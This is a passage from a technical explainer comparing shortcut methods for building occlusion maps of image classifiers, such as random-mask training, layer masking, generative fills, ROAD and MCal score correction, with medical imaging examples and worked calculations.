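| Brief retraining from the full model's weights | 961 GPU-hours, if each run takes a tenth of a full training | Training images, labels and the model's weights |
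| Dropping patches | None | Access to the inside of a vision transformer |
| Layer masking | No training, but slower model runs | Access to the inside of a convolutional network |
| Generated tissue | 127 GPU-hours, at 0.1 seconds per fill | A generator and the model's scores |
| Noisy linear fill | About an hour | The model's scores |
| Output correction | Seconds, once the scores exist | Scores for full and masked images |

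### One model for every mask

Jain and colleagues trained a ResNet-50 on ImageNet photographs with a random half of the patches blacked out, leaving the other settings unchanged. Training took about 20 hours on four GPUs, and the resulting network can score images with any mask.

As the team hid more patches, this network kept its original predictions much longer than the ordinary ResNet-50 did. That doesn't prove that its maps are better, since a model that gave every image the same answer would never change its prediction.

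The test of LIME explanations, which the ordinary network had failed, is more convincing. Hiding the patches highlighted by the new network's own explanation changed its predictions faster than hiding random patches or those highlighted by another model's explanation, so its explanations contained some information about that particular network.

In principle, random-mask training can do the work of all 961 sets of retrained models. The usual training loss, cross-entropy, is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the correct label. For any mask, the average loss is lowest when

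g(visible pixels, mask) = P(label | visible pixels, mask)

A model retrained for that mask alone would be trained to estimate the same probability. The single model has to estimate it for many masks, so it may be less accurate for each one. Random masks carry no information about the diagnosis, so the model can't learn to infer the label from their shape. Rong and colleagues note that Jethani and colleagues found a similar leak of label information in 2021, in methods that train a network to produce explanations.

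But the map describes the new model, which may rely on different signs from the model a hospital uses. In the earlier example with signs A and B, the original model used only A, so hiding A lowered its accuracy by 45 percentage points. A random-mask model trains on many images in which A is hidden and B is visible, so it learns to use B. Hiding A then lowers its accuracy by only about 2 points, as with full retraining, so its map would understate how much the original model relies on A.

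The hospital could also use the random-mask model for diagnosis, and the map would then describe the model in use. It would still be easy to misread, because this model relies on A when both signs are visible but has learned to use B when A is hidden, so hiding A barely changes its output. Random-mask training thus removes one cause of false positives but makes false negatives from duplicate evidence more likely.

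The training masks also need to resemble the test masks. When a random half of the patches is hidden, the chance of hiding every patch in a particular group of 20 is less than one in a million. Training would therefore almost never include a retina with the whole optic disc covered. It would never include a complete photograph either, so unmasked images would also be unfamiliar to the network. For a map of anatomical regions, hiding one randomly chosen region in most training images and leaving the remaining images unmasked would make more sense.

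### Starting from the finished model

Another way to save time is to start each new model from the full-image model's weights and train it briefly on masked images. Two models that share a starting point and train only a little should also differ less by chance than two trained from scratch. For a fair comparison, the full-image model needs the same amount of extra training on full images.

Lazy training, the method in the title of *Variable Importance Identification Through Lazy Training for Binary Classification*, replaces the short training run with a calculation. It treats the model's output as a linear function of small changes to the weights:

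g(x′) ≈ f(x′) + ∇f(x′) · Δ

Here x′ is a masked image, ∇f(x′) lists how fast the output changes with each weight, and Δ lists the changes to the weights. Finding the best Δ is then a regression problem. A penalty of λ times the squared size of Δ keeps the changes small enough for the approximation to hold.

The penalty affects the answer. Take the earlier outcome Y = bX₁ + cX₂ + noise, in which X₁ and X₂ have a variance of 1 and a correlation of r. If X₁ is fixed at its average and the weight on X₂ can change subject to the penalty, then

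rise in squared error = b² × [1 − r²(1 + 2λ) / (1 + λ)²]

With a correlation of 0.9, the rise is 19 per cent of b² without a penalty, which is the full retraining result. It is 39 per cent when λ is 1 and 86 per cent when λ is 10. With a very large penalty, the weight can't change and the rise is 100 per cent, the test-time value. An approximate retraining drop can therefore lie anywhere between the full retraining drop and the test-time drop, depending on a penalty that readers of the map may never see.

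A brief training run has a similar problem if it stops too early. The original glaucoma network may barely use faint signs in the nerve fibre layer when the optic disc is visible. Learning to detect them could require new internal features, which small changes to the weights can't provide. The drop in performance from masking the disc would then be too large.

Lazy training can also need a lot of memory. A ResNet-50 has about 26 million weights, so storing its derivatives for the 9,541 Leuven training photographs would take about a terabyte for each mask. Changing only the last layers would take much less, but then the earlier layers could not adapt to the mask.

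### Leaving patches out

A vision transformer turns each patch of an image into a token, a list of numbers that also encodes the patch's position. The later layers accept any number of tokens, so researchers can hide a region by deleting its tokens, without adding a black square that could distort the model's prediction.

This worked well on everyday photographs. When Jain and colleagues removed half of the patches, the transformer's predictions stayed evenly spread over the categories, unlike the ResNet's. Depending on which patches were missing, the transformer classified the flatworm that had confused the ResNet either correctly or as a sea slug, a reasonable mistake. They also removed the people from 21,634 photographs that contained other objects, and the transformer's predictions for those objects changed less than the ResNet's.

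Training the transformer with random patches missing made little difference to its behaviour. The team concluded that transformers don't need retraining for this kind of test. That follows if the aim is to avoid distortion from filling in the masked patches, but the original transformer can still fail to use a sign that a retrained one would use.

The results for medical images are less encouraging. When Sridhar and colleagues modified transformers to ignore hidden patches, their measure of missingness bias fell only from 0.170 to 0.150 for chest X-rays and from 0.187 to 0.154 for breast tissue, and it rose from 0.118 to 0.140 for brain scans. Some of the remaining measured bias could reflect evidence lost when patches were hidden. Even so, the ImageNet results don't show that the method works on medical images.

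Dropping tokens has its own problems. The remaining tokens keep their positions, so the model could still detect the shape of the gap. They also get a larger share of the model's attention than they had in training. When a mask doesn't line up with the grid of patches, Jain and colleagues drop every token it touches. A patch-sized mask (16 × 16) centred where four patches meet therefore removes all four, which is four times the intended area.

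### Masking every layer of a convolutional network

Convolutional networks can't simply skip a patch, because they slide small filters across a complete grid of pixels. Balasubramanian and Feizi (2022), in *Towards Improved Input Masking for Convolutional Neural Networks*, instead apply the mask again at every layer. Their method, layer masking, works as follows:

1. Set the hidden part of the layer's input to zero.
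2. Fill a narrow band just inside the edge of the mask with the average of the neighbouring visible values, so that the filters don't react to a sharp edge.
3. Run the layer.
4. Mark an output value as visible if at least one of the inputs it came from was visible, and pass this new mask to the next layer.

Before the final classification, the network averages its internal features over the image. Layer masking averages only the features from the visible area, so a smaller visible area doesn't automatically weaken the signal.

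With a random half of the patches hidden, a ResNet-50 with layer masking still classified more than 70 per cent of ImageNet photographs correctly. The researchers hid patches in three orders and averaged the accuracy from no patches hidden to all of them hidden:

| Method | Random order | Most relevant first | Least relevant first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black fill | 0.18 | 0.34 | 0.58 |
| Grey fill | 0.24 | 0.37 | 0.62 |
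| Layer masking | 0.58 | 0.48 | 0.70 |

With black or grey fills, hiding random patches did more damage than hiding the most relevant ones first, which lost evidence can't explain. The researchers point out that the most relevant patches tend to be next to each other, while scattered squares look like a maze. With layer masking, hiding the most relevant patches first did the most damage, as expected.

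They also tested whether a model can identify a masked object from the shape of the mask. A black mask in the shape of sunglasses, for example, still looks like sunglasses. They masked objects along their outlines, then cut each mask into four pieces, moved the pieces to the opposite corners and measured accuracy again. Layer masking gave the lowest accuracy with the intact outlines and the highest with the rearranged pieces, which they take as evidence that its results depend least on the mask's shape.

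The low accuracy with intact outlines supports that claim. The high accuracy with rearranged pieces is harder to interpret, because moving the pieces uncovers parts of the object. The network will make better use of those parts if the masking method disturbs it less, whether or not the method hides the shape of the mask.

The same experiment shows a weakness of training with masks. A ResNet-50 trained on images that included grey patches handled grey fills well, but for sunglasses and a few other categories it still seemed to use the outline of the filled area. A model trained with random square masks might likewise recognise a large optic disc from the mask that covers it.

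Layer masking doesn't remove every trace of the fill either. The band inside the mask continues whatever is just outside it, so a lesion that extends beyond the mask would also extend slightly into the hidden area. The method also requires a masked version of each type of layer, which programmers can't write if a company provides only the detector's scores. The experiments used ImageNet photographs, so the benefit for retinal photographs or X-rays is still unknown.

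### Replacing disease with healthy tissue

A generator, a model trained to produce realistic images, can fill the hidden region with plausible tissue. The detector then receives an ordinary-looking scan, so it doesn't need to be retrained. But replacing a lesion with healthy tissue does more than hide it, because the new tissue is itself evidence that the region is healthy.

Suppose a model gives a disease probability of 0.88 when a lesion is visible and 0.12 when the same place looks healthy. Replacing the lesion with healthy tissue lowers the probability by 0.76. If half of all patients have the lesion and the rest of the image gives no clue, an observer who can't see that place should estimate the average, 0.50. Hiding the lesion should therefore lower the probability by only 0.38. The drop from replacing it is larger because healthy tissue adds evidence that the patient is healthy.

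Both numbers can be useful. The first shows how the model would respond if the tissue were healthy, which may be what a doctor wants to know. The second is closer to what an occlusion map measures. To estimate it, researchers can generate many fills that fit the visible part of the image and average the model's scores across them, a method called marginalisation. With ten fills for each mask and 0.1 seconds per fill, the full map would take 53 days on one GPU.

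Averaging works only if the generator produces healthy and diseased tissue in the right proportions. Generators often mistakenly restore what the mask was meant to hide. Balasubramanian and Feizi give the example of a dog whose hidden snout may be replaced with another snout, because that is the most likely way to complete the picture. In a brain scan, the visible rim of a tumour can likewise lead the generator to redraw the tumour. If the generator restores the lesion in 80 per cent of fills, the average drop in the example above is 0.2 × 0.76, or 0.15, and the lesion looks much less important than it is.

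The generator's output is reasonable in one sense, because the visible rim does make a tumour likely. The low value correctly shows that the hidden part adds little to what remains visible, but it doesn't show how much the detector uses the hidden part. A larger mask that also covers the rim would leave the generator less evidence of a tumour.

Training the generator only on healthy people makes it less likely to restore disease, but the fill may not match the diseased tissue around it, and the join can look abnormal. For example, a generator might draw a healthy optic disc on a retina whose nerve fibres have thinned. Real eyes rarely have that combination, so even a realistic fill could cause a distribution shift for a detector trained on real eyes.

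A generator trained on patients at a specialist clinic, where disease is common, may also add lesions to healthy eyes. If it does so in 10 per cent of fills, the average probability of disease for a healthy person rises by 0.076. A map of the disease score would then mark healthy tissue as slight evidence against disease because of the added lesions. Before using a generator, researchers could ask doctors to grade its fills without telling them which parts are generated, and count how often a lesion appears or remains.

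### A simpler fill

The noisy fill that Rong and colleagues use to disguise masks needs no generator. Their method for testing explanations, ROAD ("remove and debias"), calculates each missing pixel with this rule before adding the noise:

missing pixel = (sum of its 4 direct neighbours) / 6 + (sum of its 4 diagonal neighbours) / 12

If one direct neighbour has a brightness of 160 and the other seven neighbours have 100, the missing pixel gets 110. When neighbouring pixels are also missing, the computer solves the equations for all the missing pixels together.

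ROAD took 33 seconds to evaluate one explanation method on the small CIFAR-10 photographs, about 99 per cent less than the 3,903 seconds ROAR took. The saving comes entirely from skipping the retraining, since a plain fill without retraining took only 18 seconds. ROAD's new fill is meant to make the results without retraining agree with those from retraining.

For this, the team ranked eight explanation methods with and without retraining and calculated the correlation between the two rankings:

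| Pixels removed first | Plain fill | Noisy linear fill |
|---|---|---|
| Most important | 0.15 | 0.84 |
| Least important | 0.09 | 0.94 |

They conclude that retraining is no longer necessary, which is reasonable for ranking explanation methods on images like these. But the drops with and without retraining can differ greatly in size even when they give the same ranking. In the example with signs A and B, even a perfect fill would leave the two drops far apart, because no fill can make the original model use a sign it has never learned.

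The noisy linear fill also suits scattered pixels better than solid regions. Neighbouring pixels in CIFAR-10 have a correlation of 0.89, so a missing pixel is easy to guess from visible neighbours. The fill is a sensible alternative to black for a patch over a tiny haemorrhage, but not for a circle over the optic disc, because it would replace the disc with a smooth area.

### Correcting the scores afterwards

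Sridhar and colleagues leave both the image and the network alone and correct the output. Their method, MCal, works on the logits, the raw scores for each label before conversion to probabilities. If z is the list of logits for a masked image, the corrected list is

R(z) = Wz + b

where W is a square table of numbers and b is a list of constants. With the four labels in the brain scan dataset, W has 16 numbers and b has four. Fitting them means minimising

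loss = average of CrossEntropy[R(f(x′)), label that f gives x]

where x is a full image and x′ is the same image with patches hidden. In other words, the correction should make the output for a masked image match the model's original answer for the full image. The loss is convex, meaning it has no misleading local minimum in which the fitting can get stuck, and fitting took five seconds or less in the team's tests. It needs no diagnoses, so a hospital could do it with its own images if the detector reports its scores.

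Because the distortion grows with the share of the image that is hidden, the team fitted a separate correction for each sixteenth of the image, from none hidden to 15 sixteenths. They compared the average missingness bias with that of several alternatives:

| Method | Brain MRI | Chest X-rays (CheXpert) | Breast tissue (BreakHis) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No correction, black fill | 0.118 | 0.170 | 0.187 |
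| Average-colour fill | 0.151 | 0.097 | 0.420 |
| Transformer ignores hidden patches | 0.140 | 0.150 | 0.154 |
| Random-mask training | 0.0007 | 0.027 | 0.022 |
| MCal | 0.007 | 0.009 | 0.004 |

MCal reduced the bias by 94 to 98 per cent. Random-mask training did better than MCal on the brain scans, by a factor of 11, but MCal did better on the other two datasets. Filling the masked areas with the average colour more than doubled the bias for breast tissue, so a neutral-looking colour is not necessarily harmless.

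The comparison favours MCal because it uses 16 specialised corrections, while a single retrained model has to handle every amount of masking. In the appendix, the researchers report that a single correction for all amounts typically did worse than retraining. With longer training on tabular medical data, retraining sometimes beat the specialised corrections, but a single correction also sometimes beat retraining. The results show that a quick correction can compete with retraining on this measure, but they don't establish that it is generally better.

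#### What the correction learns when the evidence is gone

MCal is fitted to match the full-image prediction, even when the mask hides all the evidence for it. Suppose 80 of 100 scans contain a tumour, the model labels all 100 correctly, and the masks completely hide 40 of the tumours. With no tumour visible, those 40 scans get the same logits as the 20 healthy ones. The correction can't separate them, so it minimises the loss by giving all 60 a tumour probability of 40/60, or 0.67.

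Hiding a tumour then lowers the predicted probability of a tumour from nearly 1 to 0.67, so the label stays "tumour". All 20 healthy scans also get that label. If the masks had hidden only eight tumours, the probability would fall to 8/28, or 0.29, and the label would change to "healthy". How important the same tumour looks can therefore depend on which masks the researchers used to fit the correction.

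The value of 0.67 is the right estimate for someone who knows how common tumours are in this group but can't see whether one is present. But a map based on it also contains information about the other patients, so it no longer shows only how the original model responds to the missing tissue.

Random-mask training has the same tendency, since it also learns from masked images with known labels. This may partly explain why these two methods did so much better than the others in the table. Both learn to predict common labels when the evidence is missing, which tends to bring label frequencies back towards normal. The bias measure doesn't reflect accuracy, so even a correction that drew labels at random in the right proportions, without using the scan, would have a bias of zero.

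#### Are the explanations better?

Sridhar and colleagues also tested LIME and SHAP, a method based on Shapley values, on the brain scans. They kept only the patches ranked most important and measured how far the probability of the original prediction fell. The probability fell less after the correction, which they interpret as a sign that the explanations had improved.

The correction would tend to produce this result even if the ranking of the patches stayed the same. It is meant to restore the original prediction when patches are missing, so it should raise the probability of that prediction for many sets of patches, including random ones. The gain over random patches would be more informative than the fall alone.

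The team also hid the top-ranked patches and found that the corrected model's prediction changed less, which they count as greater robustness. This could equally suggest that the map is poor, because hiding the patches a model uses should change its output. Planting a known sign in the scans and checking whether the corrected map finds it would help to decide between these interpretations.

#### Using MCal for an occlusion map

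Before using MCal to correct a sliding-patch map, researchers would have to fit a new correction for the size of the patch. A 32 × 32 patch covers only 0.4 per cent of a 512 × 512 image, so the closest of MCal's 16 existing corrections is the one for unmasked images, which does almost nothing.

One correction for all positions could still miss a local error. Suppose a black patch raises the score by 3 points over the optic disc, where it resembles a cup, but has no such effect at 19 other positions. The average distortion across the 20 positions is 0.15 points, so subtracting it leaves an error of 2.85 points over the disc. With enough images, fitting a separate correction for each of the 961 positions would solve this problem and take about 80 minutes at five seconds each.

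For a detector with a single disease score, the correction is a × score + b. If a is positive, the correction preserves the order of the patients and therefore the AUC. A test-set map based on AUC would be the same with and without the correction, so MCal can help only with maps of individual images or maps based on accuracy.

Correcting the masked estimates could be more useful for measurements such as cup size. In the Leuven study, a uniform shift in the estimates may explain much of the collapse in R² when the black circle covered the cup. One could fit a straight line from the masked estimates to the true cup sizes in the validation photographs, which takes seconds, then apply it to the test photographs. With enough photographs, the corrected R² would be close to the squared correlation between the masked estimates and the true sizes. A large improvement in R² would support the uniform-shift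 explanation.

### Checking the shortcuts

Random-mask training and brief retraining both estimate the retraining drop, so researchers can check them against full retraining on a few masks. Ten masks with five seeds each take 100 GPU-hours, plus 10 GPU-hours for the full-image models. It is better to choose the masks at random or from a list of anatomical regions, because choosing only regions that the approximate map marks as important would leave any it missed unchecked. The masks should also be large, since noise between seeds would hide an error of 0.001 in the AUC.

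This check doesn't work for better fills, dropped patches, layer masking or MCal when the aim is to learn what the original model relies on. A disagreement with full retraining might mean that the fill still distorts the output, or that the retrained model found other evidence. A fairer test would use a model whose reliance is known in advance. Researchers could train one on images with a planted sign that is the only clue to the label, then hide the sign and, separately, areas of the same size elsewhere. A good method should show a large drop for the sign and almost none for the other areas. Planting two copies of the sign would test whether the method also handles duplicate evidence.
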